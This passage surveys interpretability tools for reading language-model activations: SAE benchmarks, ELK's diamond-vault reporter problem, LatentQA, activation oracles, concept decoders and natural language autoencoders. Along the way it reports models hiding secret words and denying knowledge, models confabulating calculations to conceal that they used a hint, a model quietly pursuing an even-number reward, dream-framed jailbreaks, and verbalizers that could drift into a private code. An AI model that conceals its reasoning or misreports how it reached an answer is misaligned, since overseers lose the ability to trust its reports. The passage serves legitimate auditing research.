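Readable labels did help diagnose one of these failures. The features in a probe for detecting the phrase "living room" included one labeled "mentions of living rooms" and another labeled "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". Keeping only the most relevant feature slightly improved performance on the altered test data. But Kantamneni and colleagues found they could match most benefits of this kind, including spotting bad data, with simple methods that don't use an SAE.

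### AxBench and a partial rebuttal

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both whether a method can detect a concept and whether it can make a model write about it. They took 500 concepts for each test site from the labels of existing SAEs, which should have favored the SAEs, and had GPT-4o mini write examples with each concept. The simplest competitor was the difference in means, which needs no training beyond two averages:

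$$w = \mathrm{mean}(h \text{ with the concept}) - \mathrm{mean}(h \text{ without it})$$

The detection score is the chance of ranking a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency, and a zero on any of the three made the total zero. The averages over two sizes of Gemma 2 were:

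| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | n/a |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA (a light form of retraining) | n/a | 0.615 |

The SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues selected the feature using examples instead of its label. Much of the failure was due to the labels, which they say tend to describe single tokens and miss abstract concepts. But counting words does nearly as well without using the model's activations, so the detection test mostly measures topic recognition and provides little evidence about content that isn't in the text. The steering test doesn't have this problem, and features selected with examples did no better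 on it than features selected by label.

Jørgensen and Hansen replied that SAE features can steer almost as well as LoRA, though still not as well as prompting. They consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair because the model was trained to follow instructions. They matched features with the tags users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and preferred features with a strong effect on the model's output. They kept only the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. This shows that an SAE can contain features that control what the model writes, but it is much weaker evidence about a typical feature with an automatic label.

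### Finding what nobody looked for

All these comparisons start from a known concept, and the best argument for SAEs is that they don't need one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised methods need the concept specified beforehand, whereas an SAE learns its features from unlabeled activations. An auditor could list the features active in a conversation and find one labeled "the model treats this as a test" without having suspected it.

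This advantage is real, but it depends on the automatic labels, which are the weakest part of the method and performed badly in AxBench. Someone who already knows the concept can use examples to find the right feature, as Jørgensen and Hansen did with tags, but an auditor who doesn't know what to look for has only the labels. A feature labeled "question marks" might actually respond to tests, and the auditor would skip it. The SAE might also have no feature for tests, since its features needn't cover everything the model represents. Neither 2025 comparison settles how useful SAEs are for open-ended discovery. Researchers tested this more directly in 2026 by comparing SAEs with NLAs in an audit.

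### What a list of features can express

A list of features doesn't show which conclusion led to which, and it also has trouble with combinations. A dictionary with entries for "green", "red", "square" and "circle" gives the same list for a green square and a red circle as for a red square and a green circle. It could have an entry for each combination, but the number of entries would multiply with every new attribute, while a sentence needs only a different word order. The labels are also fixed, so the "Texas" feature has the same label whether the prompt mentioned Texas or the model worked it out from Dallas.

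In return, a list gives amounts, and the remainder $h - \hat h$ shows how much of the activation it leaves out. A sentence usually provides neither. A feature is also easy to manipulate. To change its amount from $z_f$ to $\alpha$ while keeping the remainder, one only has to compute

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f$$

and let the model continue from there. A sentence has no such direction attached to it, so testing a claim like "the state where Dallas is" first requires someone to decide which change to the activation would make the claim false.

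Feature labels are written in natural language, so they can still be vague. Huang and colleagues found "related to" in over 30% of Bills and colleagues' explanations. They ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. They suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations. This would make it clear what a label predicts, but readers would have to learn the language first.

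## 2021–2025: Translators trained on questions with known answers

Researchers can train a single verbalizer to answer questions about any activation, instead of labeling features one at a time. The training requires correct answers, which people can supply only for cases they understand. Researchers hope the verbalizer will also be right in cases people don't understand. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained how this could fail.

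### Two reporters with the same answers

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences might tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake. The video would look fine, but to predict it correctly, the predictor would have to represent the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output, the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

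The training answers come from people who see the video and the actions, so researchers keep to simple cases where people can be confident. Two very different reporters would get all of these right. A direct translator finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's internal state $h$ and puts it into words. A human simulator uses only the video and the actions, $x$, and works out what a person would conclude from them. If $y_i$ is the correct human answer in training case $i$, then

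$$\mathrm{Translator}(h_i) = \mathrm{Simulator}(x_i) = y_i$$

in every case, and any loss that depends only on the answers is the same for both. They differ only where a person would be fooled, and the training data leaves out exactly those cases. Errors in the data make things worse, because the simulator reproduces people's mistakes while the translator loses points for being right.

A verbalizer for a language model has a similar shortcut. Activations often preserve much of the input text, so the verbalizer can recover the text and infer the answer from it.

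Christiano and colleagues tried to fix the problem with better data. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the video truthfully. These labels would penalize a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would fail only on tricks beyond human understanding, which matter most.

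They also considered penalizing complexity, which might favor the translator because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the translator has to map the predictor's concepts onto human ones, and this mapping could be arbitrarily complex if the predictor's concepts are unfamiliar enough, while the model of a person stays the same size. Penalizing computation time seemed more promising, because a translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, and they left this possibility open.

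Their organization, the Alignment Research Center, later held a contest for solutions. Some entries proposed rewarding reporters whose answers varied more. The center replied in *ELK prize results* that a reporter could use the predictor's state as a random seed to pick any story that fits the video. Another entry, *elk contest submission route understanding through the human*, proposed requiring the model to make its predictions from the reporter's answers. A human simulator's answers would omit whatever a person couldn't notice, so the predictions would be worse.

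Christiano and colleagues reject a method if it fails in any conceivable case, so their argument doesn't show that training would actually produce a human simulator. They find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy cases would generalize honestly. Their argument does show that we can't tell which reporter we have from good performance on the training questions, or on new questions of the same kind.

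### Hidden instructions as an answer key

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, fine-tuned a language model on activations paired with questions and answers. Each conversation begins with an instruction that shapes the model's behavior, such as to talk like a pirate. A separate language model writes the instructions, the questions and the answers, so the correct answer to "What is the assistant's tone?" is available without anyone interpreting a vector. The target model processes the conversation, and the researchers save its activations $H$ from one layer. They insert these into a second model, the decoder, and train it to minimize

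$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q, H)$$

where $q$ is the question and $a_t$ is token $t$ of the answer.

Some examples leave out the instruction's activations and include only those from the user's message, or from the message and the reply. Attention may have carried the instruction forward into these later activations. The decoder can't get the answer by recovering the text of the user's message alone, but it can if it also has the reply, because pirate talk is easy to recognize. These labels are better than those made by pairing each activation with its own text, but they still describe what someone told the model rather than what the model worked out for itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists generalization among the method's technical difficulties.

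In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to improve generalization by training on about a million examples of three types. The first type is Pan and colleagues' questions, and the second is seven classification tasks rewritten as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. The third type needs no labels, so any text can serve as training data. The oracle receives the activations from 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to produce the 1 to 20 tokens before or after them.

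As in SelfIE, the activations enter through placeholders in the prompt. After the second layer, Karvonen and colleagues add the activation $v_i$ to the placeholder's own vector $h_i$, rescaled to the same length:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The rescaling lets the oracle accept vectors from different layers, or even the difference between two activations, without tuning. But it also discards the length of $v_i$, so the oracle can't use length to distinguish a strong signal from a weak one.

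Training on all three types of data gave the best results in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test that Karvonen and colleagues measured. With the total fixed at 400,000 examples, replacing many of the questions with text prediction still improved most scores. This is a little surprising, since producing the preceding text is the skill a verbalizer needs to take the shortcut. Text prediction may help anyway by teaching the oracle to read a wider range of activations.

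### Answers through a short list of concepts

An oracle's answer gives no indication of what it rests on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, addressed this by putting a bottleneck between the activation and the verbalizer. Their encoder scores each activation $a$ against 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero. It then turns these back into a vector:

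$$a' = W_{\mathrm{emb}}\, \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, a + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

The decoder, a lightly retrained copy of the target model, receives $a'$ and a question, but not $a$. The encoder never receives the question, so the 16 concepts have to be useful for many different questions.

The encoder and decoder first train together on web text, in passages of three 16-token segments. The target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processes the first two segments, the encoder compresses the target's activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third. Many concepts tend to fall out of use during this training. In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing among the top 16 for any token, until Huang and colleagues added a loss term that pushes unused concepts toward current activations.

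The decoder learns to predict the text that followed, not what the target would have written, so this stage rewards any information that helps predict the text, whether or not it affects the target's behavior. Training the decoder to match the target's predictions worked slightly worse.

In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed and the decoder learns to answer questions about what the target assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. Huang and colleagues used only dialogues in which the target's answers to several questions were consistent with the assumption. These labels are closer to what an auditor needs because they depend on the target's behavior rather than on what a person would infer from the text. With at least 36 million tokens of first-stage training, the system did about as well on the held-out attributes, age and gender, as a LatentQA decoder that received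 the full activations. A version with an ordinary SAE as its encoder did poorly.

Huang and colleagues also tested the decoder on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. They gave the decoder activations from the prompt and asked what the assistant was thinking about. When the prompt disguised the request as part of a dream, the decoder revealed the harmful action in 50% of cases. Every other method succeeded in less than 30% of cases, including giving the target model a transcript and asking it what had happened. But the target was the same small model that the jailbreak had worked on, and a more capable model might have done much better at reading the transcript. With another disguise, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so the 16 concepts had left out information that was in the activations.

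In a second test, the target had to name a prime number such as the 9,973rd, and the user's message contained a "top-secret shortcut" with the answer. Huang and colleagues had checked that the target couldn't answer without it. When the target was asked afterward whether it had used a shortcut, its answers tended to describe a clever but made-up calculation, while both their decoder and LatentQA often revealed the hint. One of LatentQA's answers, for example, said that the question had contained the number. The made-up calculations are a good reason not to rely on a model's account of itself. But the test isn't evidence that the verbalizers found anything hidden, because anyone who read the user's message would have seen the hint.

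The bottleneck lets a reader check a surprising answer against the concepts behind it. When the target refused 50 harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability in about half the cases. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts and responsibility. Huang and colleagues count this as independent support because a separate procedure wrote the labels. The support is weak, though, because the label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might also be active on many harmless requests.

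There is better evidence for a case in which the target model ranks 9.11 as greater than 9.9. The decoder's output mentioned times and dates in about 30% of such comparisons, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90%. Earlier research had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects this error, so the decoder's explanation agrees with the result of an intervention on the model.

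### Taking the answers from interventions

Interventions can also supply the training labels. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the results of three kinds of analysis. The first was the label that an automatic procedure gives to an SAE feature. The second was whether and how the target model's answer changes when an activation is replaced, for example when the target is processing "Paris is the capital of" and receives an activation from "Rome is the capital of". The third was whether the target would change its answer to a multiple-choice question if a hint such as "Hint: B" were missing.

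For the second and third kinds, the correct answer is whatever the target did. A verbalizer that says what a person would expect is therefore penalized whenever the target behaves differently, which removes much of the incentive to become a human simulator. But these labels exist only for questions that researchers have an experiment to settle, and nobody has an experiment that shows whether a model believes it is being tested.

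Li, Guo and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to explain itself better than other models can explain it. When Qwen3-8B was the target, a trained copy of it correctly predicted in 64.0% of cases the exact result of replacing an activation, compared with 54.1% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B and 5.0% for Qwen without training. When the task was to predict the effect of a missing hint, the figures were 83.4%, 58.1% and 8.9%. The explainer receives only text in the hint task, so its success there shows that it can predict its own behavior but doesn't show that it can read a vector.

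The feature task does involve reading vectors. All the explainers below had the same target, Llama-3.1-8B. The first score measures how closely their descriptions of new SAE features matched the existing labels. The second concerns whole activations, which the explainers never saw in training, and is a simulator score (times 100) like the one that Bills and colleagues used for neurons:

| Explainer | New SAE features | Whole activations |
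|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with vectors aligned beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without alignment | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| SelfIE, no training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Li, Guo and colleagues describe the advantage as privileged access, meaning that a model can report on its own internals better than other models can. But Llama-3-8B, a different model, did just as well, and aligning the vectors helped the 70-billion-parameter model considerably. They also propose a simpler explanation, that an explainer does well if its activations resemble the target's. The advantage also reduces the amount of training data needed. With only 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached between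 71% and 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure.

### Answering from the text alone

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) use "privileged" in a different sense, for information that someone can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They first tested whether the usual benchmarks require privileged information. They chose six tasks used in earlier evaluations of both LatentQA and Patchscopes, with questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The verbalizers received activations from the target model, while the transcript-only baseline, an ordinary copy of the same model, received the input text and the question.

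On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average accuracy was 0.64 for a decoder trained on LatentQA, 0.38 for Patchscopes and 0.64 for the baseline. On Ministral-8B-Instruct, it was 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68, respectively. The activations gave no overall advantage over the baseline, so high scores on these tasks aren't evidence that a verbalizer reveals anything about the target's processing.

The verbalizers might still have used more than the text and happened to get the same score. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues therefore trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input text from activations, then gave an ordinary Llama only the reconstructed text and the question. When the reconstruction used the activations of all tokens at layer 15, accuracy on the six tasks again averaged 0.64. Reconstructing the text is therefore enough to reach this accuracy, though the result doesn't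 prove that a LatentQA decoder works that way.

Verbalizers also performed badly on activations from an unrelated model. On every task, a Ministral decoder trained to verbalize Llama's activations scored at most 0.20, while a Llama decoder scored at least 0.41. This agrees with the finding that similar activations help. But because the verbalizers that work best are copies of their targets, they start with the same knowledge, which makes it harder to tell which model's knowledge an answer reflects.

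### Invented people and secret words

To test whether a verbalizer's answers come from the target's knowledge or its own, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues taught the target facts that the verbalizer had never learned. They invented people with attributes such as a country of origin and a favorite food, and fine-tuned the target on biographies and interviews about them. A verbalizer should be able to report these facts if it reads the target's knowledge, but otherwise it can only guess.

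In the first version of the data, a person's name was a clue to their attributes, as names often are in real life. The LatentQA decoder named the correct country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the baseline, which had only the text. The second version shuffled the attributes so that names no longer helped, and the scores fell to 3% and 2%. When the decoder received activations from a target trained on the shuffled facts, its answers fit the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so it was guessing from the names. In the third version the attributes were imaginary, and both LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero on everything.

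The researchers then fine-tuned the verbalizer on imaginary biographies as well, and its average LatentQA accuracy across the six attributes rose to 0.24. They also gave this kind of verbalizer activations from a target that had never learned about the imaginary people. A faithful verbalizer would have scored zero, and this one averaged 0.27. Some of its correct answers could be lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but it was still attributing facts to the target that the target couldn't have known. This is a clear demonstration of confabulation, and it means that the 0.24 isn't evidence that the verbalizer could read the target.

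Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with their own version of the shuffled data. They trained their oracles only on activations from the original model, so the oracles could not have learned the invented facts. On the open models, the oracles named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained model. On Claude Haiku 3.5 they reached 35%. These scores are low, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that the activations may contain little information about the attributes. In a similar dataset, linear probes reached only 25%. The fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance when the same questions were yes-or-no. If the target model retrieves a fact only when prompted for it, an activation from "My name is Maria Silva" need not encode her favorite food, so a verbalizer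 could fail to report it without making an error.

Stronger evidence comes from models trained to keep secrets. Each of 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never states it. Other versions were trained to assume that the user is a man or a woman and to deny knowing this. The oracle can't answer reliably from its own training or by recovering the text of the prompts, because neither contains the secrets. It identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on the model's internals. In a third test, the secret was an instruction written in base64, a standard way of encoding text, and the oracle scored 59% against 52%. This test is less convincing because the encoded instruction was in the prompt, where a reader could decode it.

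The oracles also gave useful results for a type of vector they had never trained on. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same harmless prompt. Given only the difference, the oracle could often indicate the subject of the bad advice. An auditing program scored about 2 out of 5 using the oracle's answers, the same as it did using an existing method that needs tuning for each task.

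So the shuffled biographies don't show that verbalizers can never read what a target has learned. But prompting is still a strong alternative, since making the secret-keeping model continue a text that begins "The secret is" did at least as well as the oracle on one of the three tests. Karvonen and colleagues admit that oracles often guess wrong, and that nothing in the oracles' training teaches them to express uncertainty. An oracle with 21% accuracy would give an auditor who didn't already know the secret words almost four wrong answers for every right one, all stated with the same confidence.

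## 2026: Translators trained so that the state can be rebuilt from the text

LatentQA and the activation oracles had to learn from questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need such questions, because its descriptions can be checked against the activation itself. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, counts a description as good if a second model can accurately rebuild the activation from it.

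Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design, called "Consistency Lens", in 2023. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then developed NLAs at Anthropic, and Chalnev independently built a smaller version.

### The loss

Let $h$ be an activation from one layer of the target model. The verbalizer, AV, writes a description $z$, and the reconstructor, AR, turns $z$ back into a vector. Both train to minimize

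$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\Big[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\Big]$$

which is the average squared distance between activations and their reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length one. Denamganaï notes that the same scaling applies to the reconstruction, so the error is just $2(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. The length of the original activation is lost, as it is with activation oracles.

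To make the loss easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the error one would get by always guessing the mean activation $\bar h$. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the data consist of four activations with two numbers each and a mean of (0.6, 0.6):

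| Activation | Squared distance from the mean | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.52 | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.08 |
| (0, 1) | 0.52 | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.08 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.04 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.04 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.28 | | 0.08 |

The FVE is $1 - 0.08/0.28$, or about 0.71, which would be a typical score for a real NLA. But the last two reconstructions are swapped, and guessing the mean would have been better for these activations. The swap barely lowers the score because the two activations are so similar. An NLA can therefore reach a high FVE by conveying the large differences between activations while getting the small ones wrong.

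### From vector to text and back

The verbalizer is a complete copy of the target model. Its fixed prompt contains an instruction to describe an activation vector in four or five short pieces of text, with a placeholder token where the vector belongs. The activation replaces the placeholder's word vector, and the verbalizer processes it like a word.

The activation comes from about two thirds of the way through the target, but the verbalizer's early layers expect word vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues multiply the activation by a large constant to make it much longer than a typical word vector. As a rule of thumb, they choose a length at about the 75th percentile for activations at that layer. They suspect that such a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged and reaches the layers that can use it. This is plausible because each layer only adds to the residual stream,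 but they didn't study it carefully. The verbalizer is sensitive to the choice of constant.

The reconstructor is another copy of the target, cut off after the layer $l$ from which the activation came. Its prompt presents the description as a text to summarize. If $g(z)$ is the layer-$l$ activation at the last token of this prompt, the reconstruction is

$$\hat h = W g(z) + b$$

with a learned matrix $W$ and constant vector $b$. Šekrst and Geld explain why this last step, an affine map, is useful. The vector $g(z)$ is the model's state after reading a description, while $h$ is its state while processing the original text. The two kinds of state lie in different regions of the same space, and the map carries one region onto the other.

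### A warm start on Claude's guesses

Without training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never been given a mid-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They cut texts off at random points, save the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the truncated text. They then train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.

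In each summary, Claude has to name the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next, and the last must concern the very end of the text. For example, one passage about Korean history breaks off in the middle of "Annals of the Joseon", and Claude notes in its summary that the name needs completing.

Claude never receives the activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. Given the Dallas prompt, Claude might well mention Texas, but only because Claude itself inferred it. The verbalizer would then learn to write "Texas" whether or not the target model had inferred it.

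The warm start alone usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

### Training the pair together

The main stage no longer uses summaries. The verbalizer writes descriptions of new activations, and both models learn from how well the reconstructions match the originals.

For the reconstructor this is ordinary regression. It receives a description, predicts a vector, and adjusts its weights to bring the prediction closer to $h$. The verbalizer is harder to train because its output is a series of discrete choices of words, and one can't compute how the error would change if a word changed very slightly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead, and treat the reconstructor as a fixed judge within each step. In the method they used for open models, the verbalizer writes a group of different descriptions of the same activation. Each gets a reward $r_i$ for the accuracy of its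 reconstruction, and the training compares this with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes descriptions with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* repeats the method on Qwen3-8B with groups of eight and 500 rounds of training.

The reward in the original recipe is the negative logarithm of the squared error, so halving the error brings the same gain however large it was. There is also a penalty for drifting away from the warm start. In full, the verbalizer maximizes

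$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(AV(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,AV_0(\cdot \mid h)\big)$$

where $AV_0$ is the verbalizer as it was after the warm start and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the same measure that Andreas and colleagues used to compare beliefs. Here it compares the probabilities that the old and new verbalizers give to each next token, which keeps the new one writing in much the same style.

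The FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes many more steps than the last. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, since it writes about 500 tokens for every activation.

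Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions on five tasks where they could predict what an activation should contain. Scores rose with FVE, although sometimes only slightly (from 83% to 86% on a classification task for Opus 4.6), while the quality of the writing declined steadily.

### What the loss leaves open

The text $z$ enters the loss only as the reconstructor's input. If the verbalizer swapped the words "rabbit" and "senate", and the reconstructor had learned to swap them back, the reconstructions, the loss and the FVE would all stay the same, but a person would misread every description of a rabbit. The loss also doesn't require the text to be true, and trained verbalizers make many false claims.

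Training can therefore go wrong by producing a private code, a text that the reconstructor can decode but people can't understand. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while their FVE kept rising. The warm start and the KL penalty are meant to prevent this, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably produce a code anyway.

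The other degenerate solution is for the description to copy the input. Because the reconstructor is a copy of the target model, it could read the original text and repeat the computation. On the Dallas prompt, a description that quoted the question would let the reconstructor work out Texas. The reconstruction might be excellent even though the description left out Texas, the one thing a reader couldn't get from the transcript.

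Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that some descriptions quote whole sentences from the input, but most don't. They point out that a description has fewer than 500 tokens, so it can't fully copy the many training texts that are longer. But if an activation mostly reflects the last few sentences, copying those would be enough, and they would easily fit. They also suggest that with so little space, describing the model's processing may be more efficient than quoting its input, but this is a conjecture about what the loss happens to favor.

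### Tests for a private code

If the descriptions carried a code that depended on their exact wording, rewording them should make the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by altering the descriptions and measuring how far the reconstructor's FVE fell. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its bullet points and translating it into French all caused only small drops, and the drops didn't grow during training.

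Shortening the description to two or three sentences also did substantial damage, as did removing contradictory claims to make it coherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count either result as clear evidence of a code, because both changes remove information. That is reasonable for the short summaries, but the coherent versions are more interesting. When two claims contradict each other, at least one must be false, and a careful human reader would discard one or both. The reconstructor evidently gets useful information from them. Perhaps several wrong guesses together indicate the right area, much as "Houston or maybe El Paso" would suggest Texas. The reconstructor is then reading the text differently from a person, even though the text contains no secret code.

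Denamganaï separately tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, expecting to find a private dialect. A model not involved in the NLA's training reworded descriptions from 60 conversations. Denamganaï measured the angle by which each rewording moved the reconstruction, as a percentage of the angle to the reconstruction for an unrelated conversation. The median was only 2.1%, but about one rewording in twenty moved the reconstruction by more than 25%, and these could not be identified by reading them.

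Shuffling all the words of a description moved the reconstruction by 15.2%. Denamganaï takes this to mean that any convention between verbalizer and reconstructor concerns word order rather than word choice, but the effect doesn't require a convention, since shuffling also makes ordinary English hard for people to understand. The small size of the effect seems more surprising. Angles aren't a direct measure of information, as Denamganaï warns, but the result suggests that the reconstructor relies mostly on which words appear. If so, an NLA may make little use of the grammar that was supposed to give sentences their advantage over lists of features.

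None of these tests would catch the swap of "rabbit" and "senate", because a paraphrase or a French translation would preserve the wrong word. Testing whether a word has its ordinary meaning for the reconstructor requires changing the word and checking the effect in the target model.

### Editing a description to steer the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 usually ends the next line with "rabbit". Earlier research on Claude Haiku 3.5 found that the model already represents this rhyme at the end of the first line. The NLA's descriptions of Opus 4.6's activation at the line break also mention rabbits repeatedly.

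They took one of these descriptions and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout. The reconstructor then turned both versions into vectors, and the difference between these gave a direction for steering:

$$\Delta = AR(z_{\mathrm{edit}}) - AR(z_{\mathrm{orig}}) \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

The result of the second formula replaces the activation at the line break. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, which is half as long as the activation when $\alpha = 0.5$.

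Taking the difference is important because the reconstructions are inaccurate. In Denamganaï's measurements on the smaller model, the reconstruction was about 22 degrees away from the true activation, while changing one token of the description moved the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels the errors they share, and the rescaling then enlarges what remains.

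At $\alpha = 0.5$ and above, Opus stopped writing "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in about equal numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at roughly 50%, and some of the output was odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". They also tried replacing the activation outright with the vector reconstructed from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but Haiku 3.5 consistently produced "mouse", provided that the NLA was for the layer where the earlier research had located the planning. The Haiku result is arguably more impressive because the model had to continue from a vector built from text alone.

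So the reconstructor does treat "mouse" as having its ordinary meaning, at least in this case. But the steering vector might only make the model more likely to write the word "mouse", without changing any plan. To rule this out, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for an edit that doesn't contain the answer.

In their second experiment, a user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a line of code that rewards even ones. The model almost always answers with an even number and never mentions the reward. Descriptions of the activation at the end of that line say that even numbers are rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions, averaged the resulting directions, and added the average at that token only. They repeated the procedure ten times. Opus gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector of the same kind, and every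 answer was still a number.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the description captures what the model believes about its situation before it chooses a number. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading. The steering vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. In that case the state at that token does influence the answer, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency toward a certain output, since each would respond to the steering in the same way.

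The weaker reading seems right, partly because the direction $\Delta$ depends only on the two texts. A person could write "even numbers are rewarded" and "even numbers are penalized" in the NLA's style without looking at any activation, and the reconstructor would still produce a direction that might steer the model. Successful steering is therefore good evidence that the reconstructor has learned to turn English into vectors with roughly the expected effects, but much weaker evidence that the verbalizer's original description was true of the activation. A comparison with directions from hand-written pairs would be more informative here than the comparison with random vectors.

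The reward experiment is also fragile. Whether Opus gives even numbers depends on the size of the promised reward and small details of the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the result doesn't seem to replicate through the public version of the model.

### Chalnev's cycle-consistent oracles

Chalnev took the idea from translation between human languages, where translating a sentence into another language and back should give something close to the original. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* applies this to activations from the middle of Qwen3-8B. The verbalizer and the reconstructor are lightly retrained copies of that model. Descriptions have at most 128 tokens, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction.

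Chalnev's recipe differs most from Anthropic's in its warm start. The verbalizer first trained on about 50,000 examples, a mix of LatentQA questions and nearby-token prediction tasks. It then trained for 4,000 steps with reinforcement learning, writing four descriptions of each activation.

As a first check, Chalnev turned 1,000 activations into text and back, then looked for which of the 1,000 was closest to each reconstruction. The original was the closest 95.7% of the time and among the five closest 99.1% of the time. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information, which a few words can supply, so Chalnev treats this as a sign that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good.

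The descriptions usually get the situation right but the details wrong. For a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, the verbalizer wrote about Sarah giving away marbles.

Chalnev then compared the descriptions with linear probes on yes-or-no questions. The probes worked on the activation itself, while GPT-5 answered the same questions from the description. These are the accuracies in percent, using either the last token of each text or all tokens:

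| Question | Probe, last token | Description, last token | Probe, all tokens | Descriptions, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the film review positive? | 88.5 | 72.5 | 87.0 | 79.5 |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0 | 61.3 | 96.2 | 70.8 |
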